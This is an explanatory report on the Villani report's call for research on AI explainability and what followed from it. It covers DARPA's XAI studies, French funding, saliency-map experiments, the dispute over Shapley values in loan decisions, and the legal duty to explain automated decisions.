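# The Villani Report's Call for Research to Open AI's Black Boxes, and What Came of It

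## What the Villani report asked for

The Villani report is a study of artificial intelligence (AI) policy that Cédric Villani, a mathematician and at the time a member of the French parliament, delivered to the French government in March 2018. Most of it concerns data, research, jobs and industry, but one short section, "Ouvrir la boîte noire" ("Opening the black box"), deals with the difficulty of explaining AI programs' decisions. In machine learning, the branch of AI behind most recent progress, a program learns from examples how to make decisions instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The results are often good, but often nobody, including the program's makers, can say why it reached them. Villani wanted the state to support research into explaining such programs, and he called the need urgent.

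Prime Minister Édouard Philippe commissioned the work as a parliamentary mission, which ran from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018. It was planned to last four months, but Villani told fellow parliamentarians on 5 April 2018 that the subject had proved too complex for that (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 14*, 2018). His team had six members: Marc Schoenauer of the computer science institute INRIA, four staff of the Conseil national du numérique, which advised the government on digital policy, and an engineer from the defence procurement agency. Villani (2018) titled the report *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, playing on a phrase that can mean giving AI a direction, a meaning or an explanation. He used the third meaning to cover both explaining AI to the public and research on making AI itself explainable.

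### Why a learned model is hard to explain

Villani used "black box" to mean a system whose inputs and outputs anyone can observe but whose internal workings are poorly understood. He contrasted black boxes with older programs, in which a programmer writes the rules. A bank's program might, for example, refuse a loan if the applicant's monthly income is below a certain sum. Anyone with access to the code can find the rule that led to a refusal. Villani called these rule-based models explainable by definition.

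A program that sorts photographs of cats from photographs of dogs receives each photograph as a table of pixel values, and it is practically impossible to write rules about pixel values that would sort every picture correctly. Engineers therefore use a deep neural network, a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic units, and adjust its numerical weights on labelled photographs until its answers are right. The result is a very long list of numbers, none of which is a rule about ears or muzzles. Villani spoke of thousands of input pixels and hundreds of thousands or even millions of weights (a small network by present standards), and judged it almost impossible to follow the calculation through to the decision.

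Writers on the subject use some terms loosely, so this report defines them here. Explainability (in French, *explicabilité*) is the degree to which someone can account for a system's decisions in terms that a given person understands. An account that satisfies a credit analyst may mean nothing to the applicant. Interpretability is research on understanding a model's own workings, whether by building a readable model or by studying a trained one. A model is explainable by construction if it is simple or structured enough for people to read directly, like a short list of rules. Such a model is its own explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that researchers apply to a model after its training, and it can be wrong about the model.

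Villani granted that rule systems, simple decision trees and Bayesian networks (diagrams that set out explicit probabilities) are easier to explain than deep learning. But he thought they generally performed worse, so he saw a tension between the need for explanation and the wish for efficiency. He gave no measurements to support this. The claim is plausible for photographs, but critics later disputed it for tables of incomes and debts, the kind of data used in loan decisions.

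In an inset on what people do not understand about deep learning, Villani wrote that random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, are black boxes too, although a person could read any one of the trees. He concluded that the problem is less the type of model than the failure to describe the result intelligibly in each new case, and in particular to point out which features of the case mattered most.

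That diagnosis favours explanations that list which inputs counted in one decision about one person. Villani's own loan rule provides a different kind. It tells a refused applicant that her income fell below a stated sum, and so what income would have been enough. Being told only that income mattered most would give her neither fact. In the inset, Villani also blamed the opacity on the huge number of dimensions in data such as images, then remarked that explanation matters little for an image and far more for a loan. But a loan file has far fewer dimensions than an image, so the cause he gave fits loans less well.

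### The argument for explanation

Villani set aside AI's existential threats to humanity as "purely speculative" and focused on the everyday algorithms that arrange news feeds, steer purchases and affect access to jobs and credit. He told parliament more bluntly that the singularity, the hypothetical moment when AI escapes human control, was not the danger now and would not be for a long time. According to the Assemblée nationale's minutes, he attributed this view to every expert in Europe working on the subject and named one, Yann LeCun. He therefore thought explanations were due to loan applicants, defendants and patients, and was not thinking of engineers who might want to check a system for aims they had not intended.

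Villani argued that an automated decision is hard to justify unless someone can explain it. Credit, employment, housing, justice and health matter so much in a person's life that a society cannot accept unjustified decisions about them. He concluded that important decisions in at least these fields must be explained. He treated this as a matter of principle, and added that people would not accept the technology in the long run without such explanations.

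The argument depends mostly on its first step, which is open to challenge. A bank could argue that an opaque model is justified because it predicts defaults better than loan officers do, which leaves borrowers as a group better off. The natural answer is that a good record justifies using the model but does not by itself justify refusing a particular applicant. Villani did not state that answer, but he came close a few pages later, when he recalled the French data protection law of 1978. That law gives each person the right to learn and contest the reasoning behind automated processing when others use its results against them, so a bank could not satisfy it by showing that borrowers benefit on average.

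A decision can also be explainable without being justified. A rule that refuses everyone from a certain district is easy to explain but indefensible. Besse, Garivier and colleagues, among the report's first academic readers, noticed a related gap and asked in their slides, *Un bref aperçu du rapport Villani 2018* (2018), what had become of the quality of the decisions.

Villani's other argument was that opacity can hide the source of discrimination, so that nobody can tell whether the fault lies in the algorithm, its training data, or both. His examples included Google's advertising algorithms, which were more likely to offer lower-paid jobs to women, and crime prediction software that led to more surveillance of poor African American neighbourhoods. He then stated that all these algorithms merely reproduce discrimination already present in their data, which is hard to reconcile with his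 claim that the origin of such biases is hidden. Besse and colleagues asked whether he had overlooked existing research on fair learning and on disparate impact, the harm that an apparently neutral criterion does to a particular group.

People can find biases like these by examining a system's outputs, without opening the black box. Opening it helps engineers correct the bias, because they need to know whether to change the data or the algorithm. But the need to detect discrimination supports outside testing at least as well as it supports research on explanation, and Villani asked for both.

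### Three lines of research, and audits beside them

The research plan was American. In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the United States Department of Defense, had invited proposals for a programme called Explainable AI. Villani recommended that France invest in the same three lines of research:

- models that are more explainable;
- user interfaces that are more intelligible;
- the cognitive mechanisms at work in producing a satisfactory explanation.

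Only the first of these is clearly a job for computer scientists and mathematicians. Villani also wanted design, psychology and neuroscience involved, because he saw explainability as a concern for the whole scientific community, not just developers. His reasoning is sound, since whether an explanation works depends on how it is presented on screen and what the person reading it can take in. Those things need to be studied even if the algorithms improve.

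Villani described DARPA's aim as systems explainable by construction, but his own inset had asked for a description of each result, which a post-hoc method could supply while the model itself stayed opaque. He did not choose between the two approaches or say that they differ. None of the three lines deals directly with faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. An explanation can be satisfactory in the psychologist's sense and still be false, because it only has to satisfy the person who receives it.

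Villani argued that because nobody could guarantee in advance how a learned model would behave, inspectors must be able to check it afterwards against the law. In 2018 they hardly could, because audit methods were at an early stage and trade secrets, personal data protection and state secrecy obstructed inspection. He proposed a body of sworn experts whose findings would count as evidence in court. Judges, independent authorities and the Défenseur des droits (the French ombudsman for rights) could call on them during an investigation. Elsewhere in the report, he suggested that the national metrology laboratory, which already tests products and instruments, develop the methods for evaluating AI.

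These experts could examine documents and databases, but Villani thought that reading the source code would not always be necessary or useful. He was right about learned models, because their behaviour lies in the weights and the code reveals little about it. The experts could instead test the system from outside. For a recruitment website, they would submit very large numbers of artificial CVs, representative of the site's job seekers, from men and women with the same careers, and compare the interviews granted or the average salaries offered. The law could oblige the company to open a special interface for such tests, and another AI program might generate the artificial users.

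Villani wanted citizens' groups and journalists to have similar means, and he gave an example of what they could do. In 2016 reporters at the American news organisation ProPublica analysed the scores that a program called COMPAS had given to defendants. By Villani's account, they found that the program overestimated the risk of reoffending twice as often for black Americans as for white Americans.

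Such a test can show that equally qualified women, as a group, receive fewer interviews, but it cannot show why one particular woman received none. An explanation of her rejection, such as "too little experience," may sound innocent until someone compares thousands of cases. So neither proposal can replace the other. Villani pointed out that a company could cheat a test from outside by showing inspectors a different version of its program from the one it uses on the public. He reminded readers that manufacturers had programmed cars to cheat in emissions tests.

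### What an English reader finds

The official English version, *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (Villani, 2018), omits that warning. It loses more in its translation of *explicabilité*. The introduction and summary convey the idea correctly, but in the ethics chapter, which contains the recommendation itself, the translators mostly wrote "accountability" and used even vaguer wording at the decisive point.

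| French text | Literal sense | Published English |
|---|---|---|
| "Soutenir la recherche sur l'explicabilité" (heading) | Supporting research on explainability | "Supporting Research into Accountability" |
| "la recherche sur l'explicabilité de l'IA" (the recommendation) | research on the explainability of AI | "research into understanding the nature of AI" |
| "explicables par construction" (DARPA's aim) | explainable by construction | "explained in terms of their structure" |
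| "obtenir des comptes" (on automated decisions) | obtaining an account from those responsible | "accountability" |

The last row shows how the wording can mislead readers. Accountability means that someone must answer for a decision, and a bank can be fully accountable for a model that nobody understands. Villani's English text uses one word for both answering for a model and understanding it, so a reader who turns to the ethics chapter for detail could mistake a call for scientific research for a call for stricter liability. The mention of DARPA's Explainable AI programme is the best clue that the report is calling for research.

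### No price and no dates

Villani set no budget or timetable for the explainability research in either the French or the English version. The only sums in that passage are for American research. He guessed that DARPA's programme of 13 projects came to several tens of millions of euros, and reported that Oregon State University alone had received 5.2 million over three years for eight researchers. In the chapter on research policy, he proposed four to six interdisciplinary AI institutes that could take on the work. Each would have a term of at least seven years, and their strategic themes would include explainability, validation, transparency, causality and fairness. The state would pay the institutes' basic costs and match private contributions, but he did not estimate how much it would spend.

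At the hearing of 5 April, the deputy Marie-Noëlle Battistel asked what the proposals would cost and when they would happen. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, Villani replied that his team had made many calculations but had chosen to leave the amounts out of the report, because the budget lines differed so much in size that a total would have meant adding cabbages to carrots. On timing, he said that academic and industrial research was the most urgent item and that the spending could be spread over time.

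## The research programmes and what their user studies found

Villani wanted to copy DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which was only ten months old when he recommended it. The American programme began work in May 2017 and ended in 2021. Its managers decided early on to judge explanations by experiments on people. Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that what matters is how much an explanation helps the person using it, although measuring explainability automatically would be convenient. A partly French team later applied the same principle to a common kind of explanation for images. In both countries, explanations helped people with some tasks but not with others.

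### DARPA's three strategies

Eleven teams built explainable systems and the interfaces to go with them, while a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Between them they covered the three lines of research that Villani listed. For the first line, the models themselves, DARPA had three technical strategies in mind:

- interpretable models, which are structured enough for people to read, such as lists of rules with probabilities attached;
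- deep explanation, which alters deep learning so that a network learns more explainable internal features or generates explanations along with its answers;
- model induction, in which a program experiments on any model as a black box and infers a simpler model that approximates it.

Villani wrote that DARPA was funding systems explainable by construction, but that describes only the interpretable models. Model induction produces post-hoc explanations without opening the black box. Deep explanation could be either built in or post-hoc. One idea was to adapt image-captioning programs so that a second network would put the first network's decisions into words. Gunning and Aha noted that the second network could do this without explicitly identifying the features the first one used. Such an explanation might read well but misrepresent how the first network reached its decision.

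DARPA also had different people in mind, typically an intelligence analyst deciding which of a program's alerts to pursue or an operator sending out an autonomous vehicle. Both can learn over time how a system behaves, and can overrule it. A method that serves the analyst well may therefore be of little use to Villani's loan applicant, who deals with the system once and has no power to overrule it.

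Matt Turek, who managed the programme in its second half, summarised the results in a set of slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. He counted about 12,700 participants in the teams' user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the other 10,800 worked alone, many of them online. People preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that did not, but explanations improved their performance only on tasks hard enough that they needed the help. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. The effort of interpreting an explanation could make people perform worse.

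Turek presented these points as takeaways, without effect sizes. They come from separate studies of various tasks, because DARPA dropped its plan to give the teams common test problems. Still, the gap between what people liked and what helped them is relevant to Villani's third line of research, the mechanisms that produce a "satisfactory" explanation, because a team that aimed only at satisfaction could succeed without helping anyone. The psychologists had hoped to build a computational model of how explanation works, but produced only descriptive ones.

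One of Turek's examples shows that understanding a model is different from knowing whether it is right. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system that checks medical images for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and explains each decision by showing similar cases from its training data. Radiologists who used it could predict its answers better than they could predict the condition itself.

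Gunning and Aha shared Villani's belief that the most accurate methods tend to be the least explainable. They illustrated it with a sketched graph, which they called "notional", rather than with measurements. In at least one of the programme's projects, however, work on explanation improved accuracy. A team at the University of California, Berkeley used algorithms developed for explanation to check whether an image classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence as in its training. According to Turek, accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on pictures of birds, and by a little over one percentage point on dogs and aircraft. The gains were modest, and the classifier was still a deep network that nobody could interpret.

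### The Oregon State studies

The one DARPA grant that Villani described in detail went to Oregon State University. He reported it as 5.2 million euros, which at the exchange rate of early 2018 was roughly the 6.5 million dollars that the news site Gizmodo had earlier reported for eight professors there. The university's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2021) describes a grant to eight computer scientists that began in 2017 and was worth 7.1 million dollars over four years. This is almost certainly the same grant, and the two studies described below carry the same DARPA grant number.

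Dodge, Anderson and colleagues described their work in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (2021). They began with a simple computer game in which an AI agent controls a tank and chooses which of four areas to attack. The 124 participants watched the agent make 14 decisions, predicting each one beforehand, and at the end of the two-hour session they wrote down how they thought it worked. One group saw no explanations. Another saw saliency maps, which colour the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent. A third saw bars showing which kinds of reward the agent expected from each choice, and a fourth saw both.

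No design was clearly best, although only the group with both maps and bars described the agent significantly better than the group without explanations. The bars helped people predict the next move more than the maps did, but success varied widely from one decision to the next in all four groups, and nobody seemed to improve with practice. The researchers suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of the agent because it had no coherent model of the game. They therefore built an agent for a version of the strategy game StarCraft II that plans by predicting several possible futures, and showed users those predictions. In a comparison with 11 people in each group, users who saw the predicted futures made 48 remarks about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 from the other group.

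The researchers also noticed that participants had to invent a method of inspection as they went along. So they adapted one from the US Army, the after-action review, in which soldiers go over what should have happened, what did happen and why. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested the adapted version on 65 people who knew strategy games but had never taken a course in AI. All of them saw the same explanations and looked for the same ten faults in the agent's reasoning. The agent really had these faults, though the researchers exaggerated some to make them noticeable. The 33 people who followed the review found 23 per cent of the faults on average, compared with 8 per cent for the 32 who searched however they liked.

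The review made people write more, which might by itself explain part of the difference. They filed about 13 problem reports each, against 6 in the other group. But a larger share of their reports was also right, 18 per cent against 12, whereas merely guessing more often should have lowered that share.

Even the better group missed three faults in four. The display came from the search tree that the agent had used to choose its move, although it showed only five of the 20 moves searched, so unfaithful explanations did not cause the low scores. People had accurate information about the agent's reasoning but mostly could not use it until someone gave them a procedure, and even then they did not use it very well. That supports Villani's view that explanation needs psychologists and designers as well as computer scientists. It is less encouraging for his refused applicant, who will not get a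 tutorial of half an hour or more before she reads the bank's letter.

### What France paid for

President Emmanuel Macron announced a national AI strategy in March 2018, following Villani's report. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), by France's court of auditors, the Cour des comptes, puts state spending on the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, at just under 1.3 billion euros, nearly half of it on research. The total is approximate because the administrations in charge had kept no full and rigorous count and had great difficulty reconstructing the figures when the auditors asked for them.

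The auditors' table for this phase divides the research money among institutes, professorial chairs, doctoral contracts, computing and partnerships, but not by subject, so it doesn't show how much went to explainability. Their table for the second phase, from 2023 to 2025, lists 221 million euros planned for AI that is trustworthy, energy-efficient or built into devices. None of the seven schemes listed there has explanation as its stated purpose. According to the auditors, about a third of Villani's recommendations were still largely unimplemented in 2025.

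The institutes are the clearest case of the state doing what Villani proposed. He had asked for four to six, and in April 2019 an international jury chose four, known as the 3IA institutes, in Paris, Grenoble, Toulouse and on the Côte d'Azur, which together have 150 chairs. But the Cour des comptes found that the state had funded AI research over too short a horizon, rather than for the long terms Villani had wanted, and that the institutes' future remained uncertain until the second phase turned them into "IA Clusters". They began operating properly only in 2021, and the auditors thought this delay risked leaving their research plans out of date.

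Some of the French work on explanation began outside the strategy. DEEL, a Toulouse project on dependable and explainable machine learning for industry, started in 2018 and joined the city's new institute, ANITI, in 2019. DEEL also produced Xplique, a free software toolbox of many explanation methods. In Confiance.ai, a programme that did come out of the strategy, manufacturers and research institutes worked from 2021 on making AI reliable enough for industrial products, with explainability as one of several aims.

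Public audit capacity has grown, though not through the body of sworn experts that Villani proposed. In 2025 the government set up INESIA, an institute for evaluating AI and its security, which links existing bodies and is not a separate legal entity. These bodies include the national metrology laboratory, which Villani had wanted to do such work, and PEReN, a state office of data scientists who help regulators examine digital platforms. The auditors found that none of the 36 million euros planned for this work had been committed by June 2025.

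### A test of saliency maps

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people understand an image classifier. They worked within DEEL and received some of the strategy's money through ANITI's grant, along with funding from the US Office of Naval Research and National Science Foundation.

A saliency map is a form of feature attribution, a post-hoc explanation that gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. For a photograph, the inputs are pixels, and the numbers are shown as a heat map over the picture. The method called Saliency measures how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed very slightly. SmoothGrad does this for many copies of the picture with random noise added and averages the results. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how far the score falls. Grad-CAM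 uses a late layer of the network and marks broader regions. These methods often produce different maps for the same picture, so they need to be tested to find out which of them, if any, is useful.

Colin and colleagues reasoned that a person who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. Each participant studied five pictures along with the model's answers and, in most groups, heat maps. The participant then saw seven new pictures without maps and guessed the model's answer, which was not always correct. Showing maps during the test could have given away the answer without teaching anything about the model. Each participant completed three rounds of study and testing. The researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of a group that had never seen maps, and combined the three rounds into a single score. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference.

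The researchers compared six methods. Another group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the picture regardless of the model, to check whether any map at all made people pay closer attention. The researchers gathered data from 1,150 people on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. After screening, they had about 240 people for each of three tasks, or about 30 per group. Nobody took part in more than one group.

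The first task used a model trained on biased photographs to tell huskies from wolves, so that it judged by the background, snow or grass, rather than the animal. In the second, a model sorted leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which were often confused by a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first and third tasks, the model was wrong about half the pictures shown, so participants who simply named the right animal would do badly.

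| Maps shown during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Maps unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The maps were most useful for exposing the bias. By the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted the husky model correctly 84 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for those without maps. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also gave significant gains. The gains were smaller on the leaves, where only Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better than no maps. Saliency had been among the weakest methods on the dogs, so a method that does well on one task may not do well on another. No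 method helped on the foxes.

Colin and colleagues concluded from the results with unrelated maps that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The participants' scores suggest this for the dogs and the foxes but not for the leaves, where people who saw unrelated maps did about as well as those who saw no maps.

The maps helped less when the highlighted regions looked more alike in the two classes, which may explain why they failed on the foxes. A heat map can show that the model used the ears, but not whether their length, shape or colour mattered. The fox maps were not noticeably more complicated than the others. They were also no less faithful, as measured by a common test that deletes the pixels a map ranks highest and records how far the model's score drops. Across the two tasks where maps did help, some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful.

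This account is plausible, but it rests on only three tasks, which also differ in other ways. The husky model followed a simple rule based on snow. The fox model's mistakes may follow no rule that people could learn from 15 pictures, whatever kind of explanation they were given. Participants were also laypeople paid $1.40 for a few minutes' work, and Colin and colleagues acknowledged that experts might need something different.

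The finding about faithfulness means that passing the deletion test does not make a map useful to anyone, although researchers had been using that test to decide which methods were best. Explanations still need to be true, since a map that taught people the wrong rule would lower their score. Villani had asked for explanations that point out which features of a case mattered most. A heat map does that, and it was enough when the feature was snow. With the foxes, people learned which part of the image influenced the model but still could not predict its output.

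Studies of more everyday decisions have been similarly disappointing. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice*, reported that explanations did not help people detect fraud or match scientific papers with suitable reviewers. They attributed this to researchers usually developing the methods for narrow technical objectives that have little to do with their claimed uses.

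## Explaining a refused loan

To take Villani's example of a refused loan, suppose a bank's model approves an applicant only if she has both a sufficient income and a permanent employment contract. One applicant has neither, and the model refuses her. Because this model is simple enough for anyone to read, it is a good test of the explanations researchers have devised for opaque models.

### Three explanations of one refusal

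The most popular kind of feature attribution uses Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley invented for sharing out what a group of players earns together. Here the players are the features in the loan file and the earnings are the model's output, with approval counting as 1 and refusal as 0. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over all orders in which someone could reveal the features. The formula, which Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give in fuller notation, is:

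φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out feature i, and n is the total number of features. v(S) is the model's average output over a reference population when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest vary. The second bracket is the change in that average when feature i is also set to the applicant's value. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

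Suppose that half the reference population has a sufficient income, half has a permanent contract, and the two are independent. With nothing known about the applicant, her expected approval is 1/4. If the bank reveals her income first, expected approval drops to 0 and revealing her contract afterwards changes nothing, so the whole drop is attributed to income. If it reveals her contract first, the whole drop is attributed to the contract. Averaging the two orders gives each feature a contribution of −1/8.

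A sufficient reason is a set of input values that guarantees the model's decision whatever the other inputs are, and that would no longer guarantee it if any value were removed. This applicant's refusal has two sufficient reasons, her low income and her lack of a permanent contract, each of which is enough by itself.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In her case, both the income and the contract would have had to be different, because the loan is refused as long as any one of the sufficient reasons remains.

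She most needs to know that she must meet both conditions, and the equal scores don't show this. If she reads that income and contract counted equally, she may find a better-paid temporary job, apply again and be refused again. A second bank that lends to anyone who meets either condition would also refuse her, and would also give the two features equal scores, −3/8 each. If both banks report only which factors mattered and in what proportion, she receives the same letter from each, even though the better-paid job would have been enough at the second.

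| Model and applicant | Shapley values | Sufficient reasons | What would have won approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions required; she meets neither | income −1/8, contract −1/8 | income alone; contract alone | changing both |
| Either condition enough; she meets neither | income −3/8, contract −3/8 | income and contract together | changing either |
| Both conditions required; she has only the contract | income −3/8, contract +1/8 | income alone | changing income |

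Counterfactuals also have a weakness, because with real incomes and debts many different changes would usually reverse a refusal, and the bank chooses which to mention. Some, such as being ten years older, are no use to the applicant. But the bank can easily verify a counterfactual by running the altered file through the model and checking whether the answer changes.

### The dispute over feature attribution

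A Shapley value compares an applicant with other people, so it can change with the comparison group even if her file and the model stay the same. If the two conditions hold independently with probabilities p and q, each of the first applicant's scores is −pq/2. That is about −0.41 in a prosperous population where nine in ten people meet each condition, and −0.005 in a population where one in ten people meet each.

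The choice of reference population can also change the ranking. If 90 per cent of the second bank's reference population has a sufficient income but only 10 per cent has a permanent contract, income scores −0.855 and the contract −0.055. Swapping the percentages swaps the scores, although in both cases meeting either condition alone would have got her the loan. Somebody has to choose the population, and could defensibly use all past applicants, approved customers or the general public.

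Attribution methods also disagree with each other, as they did over which pixels mattered in a photograph. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared methods on text, images and tables, including a set of German credit records, and found frequent disagreement on all three types of data. They also interviewed 25 data scientists. Most had met such conflicts at work, and they generally had no principled way to settle them.

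Huang and Marques-Silva, whose work was partly funded by ANITI, the 3IA institute in Toulouse, raise a more fundamental objection. They call a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature is never needed either to keep the decision or to change it. In the last row of the table, an applicant with a permanent contract and a low income is refused because of her income alone. Her contract is therefore irrelevant, but it still scores +1/8.

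*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had already listed several faults of this kind, including relevant features that score zero. Huang and Marques-Silva proved that the faults can occur in models with arbitrarily many features. In one example, a model takes four yes-or-no features and outputs yes only if the fourth is present and exactly one of the other three is missing. When all four are present, the output is no, and it stays no if the fourth is removed. Yet the fourth feature gets the largest score, 0.17, while each of the others gets −0.12.

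No bank would want a model that rejects people for having every qualification, but a learned model might contain something equally odd. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) reports the same fault in a decision tree, a type of model that lenders do use. It is less clear how often the fault occurs. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that, with four features, an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score in at least about 250 of the 65,536 possible models, and this guaranteed share shrinks quickly as features are added. They describe the bound as loose, so the true share may be far higher. The mild form of the fault occurs even in a rule as simple as "income and contract".

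The natural defence of Shapley values is that they measure average influence. A permanent contract does help at this bank, where people who have one are approved half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for people in general. The score of +1/8 reflects that help, even though the contract was no use to this applicant. On this view, the critics have proved that average influence differs from logical necessity, but nobody should have expected the two to match. Defenders can add that a sufficient reason must hold for every conceivable combination of inputs, including absurd ones such as a 20-year-old with 30 years' work experience, whereas an average can give those little or no weight. NeurIPS, the conference that published the best-known work on Shapley explanations, rejected Huang and Marques-Silva's paper in 2023.

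This defence works for an analyst who wants to know what generally drives a model, but it does not help a bank that sends an applicant the scores as its reasons for refusing her loan.

Marques-Silva's group later tried to repair the scores. One repair replaces the average output, v(S), with 1 if the features in S guarantee the decision and 0 if they do not. The applicant with only a contract then gets a score of 1 for income and 0 for the contract, which removes the fault. But the applicant with neither gets 1/2 for each feature at both banks, so she still cannot tell from the scores whether she must change one thing or two.

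Exact explanations are often hard to compute. Shapley values are intractable to calculate exactly in general, and Huang and Marques-Silva call the output of SHAP, the popular software for estimating them, a heuristic approximation. Sufficient reasons are quick to find if someone can list the model's answer for every possible input, but that list doubles in length with each yes-or-no feature and passes a million rows at 20 features. For larger models, a program has to prove that no combination of values for the remaining inputs would change the decision. Izza and Marques-Silva, in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (2021), did this for random forests of the sizes common in practice, using software built for logic puzzles with very many variables. Villani had counted random forests among the black boxes, so their method gave exact explanations of a model that people cannot read. Exact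 explanations of large neural networks have proved much harder to compute.

### Whether readable models perform worse

None of this would be necessary if banks used models that people could read. Villani thought such models generally performed worse. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputed this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the original model, because an explanation that matched it everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. She also argued that when data consist of meaningful features, as in a loan file, complicated models often predict no better than simple ones.

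Rudin's first argument applies to explanations that approximate a model, but not to sufficient reasons or counterfactuals, which can be exactly true of one decision without describing the rest of the model. Her second argument is empirical, and she had some evidence for it. A list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, the program ProPublica had investigated. In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO helped run a competition to explain black-box models of credit risk. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead, and reported that it was as accurate as the neural networks they had tried.

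An older and broader comparison was less favourable to readable models. Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues tested 41 methods on eight sets of credit data in *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring* (2015). Several, including random forests, predicted default better than logistic regression, the industry's standard method, which adds up weighted features and is fairly easy to read. So Villani had some grounds for his view even for loans. But logistic regression is an old method, and the comparison did not settle how well a better model that was still readable could do.

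Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues took up that question in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), comparing seven common machine-learning methods with seven kinds of generalised additive model. These models draw a separate curve for each feature and add up the curves' values, so a person can see from the income curve how much any income contributes to the prediction. After 68,500 runs on 20 tables of data, the researchers concluded that there was no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

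The black boxes have improved as well. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), Hollmann, Müller and colleagues trained a neural network on millions of artificial tables to make predictions from new tables straight away. It beat the previous best methods by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 rows. Banks mostly have far more rows than that, but the result is a reason to keep the question open. On present evidence, a lender gives up little accuracy, and sometimes none, by choosing a good readable model. A large lender may still care about a very small loss of accuracy because it affects many loans.

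Readability is also a matter of degree. Villani called rule-based systems explainable by definition, but *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) points out that the hand-written rules of earlier expert systems became too complex for users to follow. Researchers were already working on that problem in the 1970s. A bank with 3,000 lending rules could find the one that led to a refusal and still be unable to tell the applicant what would have got her the loan.

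France's banking supervisor, the ACPR, takes a middle position. Its report on a "tech sprint" about explainability describes a continuum between black boxes and fully interpretable AI, and says that Rudin's wish to do away with black boxes is often an ideal to aim for rather than a realistic objective. In 2020 the ACPR had proposed four levels of explanation, chosen according to the audience and the risk, ranging from a simple account of what the system does to one detailed enough for an auditor to replicate the system's results. Beaudouin and colleagues reason similarly, and add that an explanation is worth providing only if its benefits to society exceed its costs. Villani, by contrast, held that explanation is a matter of principle when someone's access to credit is at stake, and the law has moved closer to his position.

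### What the law requires

Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022) observe in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* that French and European legal texts use the idea of explicability in several senses. An explanation that meets one rule may therefore fail another.

The most detailed French rules apply to public bodies, not to private banks. Under a law of 2016 and a decree of 2017, an authority that uses an algorithm to make a decision about a person must tell her so. If she asks, it must also explain clearly how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, what operations it carried out, and its parameters and their weights as applied to her case. If a public lender used the model with two conditions, it could comply by giving her the rule and her own data. Shapley values resemble the weights in the decree, but they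 are not parameters of the model. They come from a later calculation, which depends on a population that the model may never use. A sufficient reason or a counterfactual would be accurate but incomplete, since neither describes the model's operations.

In June 2018, three months after Villani's report, the Constitutional Council went further. It ruled that an authority that lets an algorithm decide alone must have enough command of it to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to her. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation therefore cannot be the sole basis of a decision. That restriction does not clearly exclude a neural network that stops learning before anyone uses it. The duty to explain in detail is the greater obstacle for such a network, and none of the three explanations would satisfy it without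 an account of how the system works.

Private lenders come under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The leading case here began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court held that the company had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved", and another asked the EU's highest court what this requirement meant in practice. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling of 27 February 2025. The company must do more than hand over the algorithm; it must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how.

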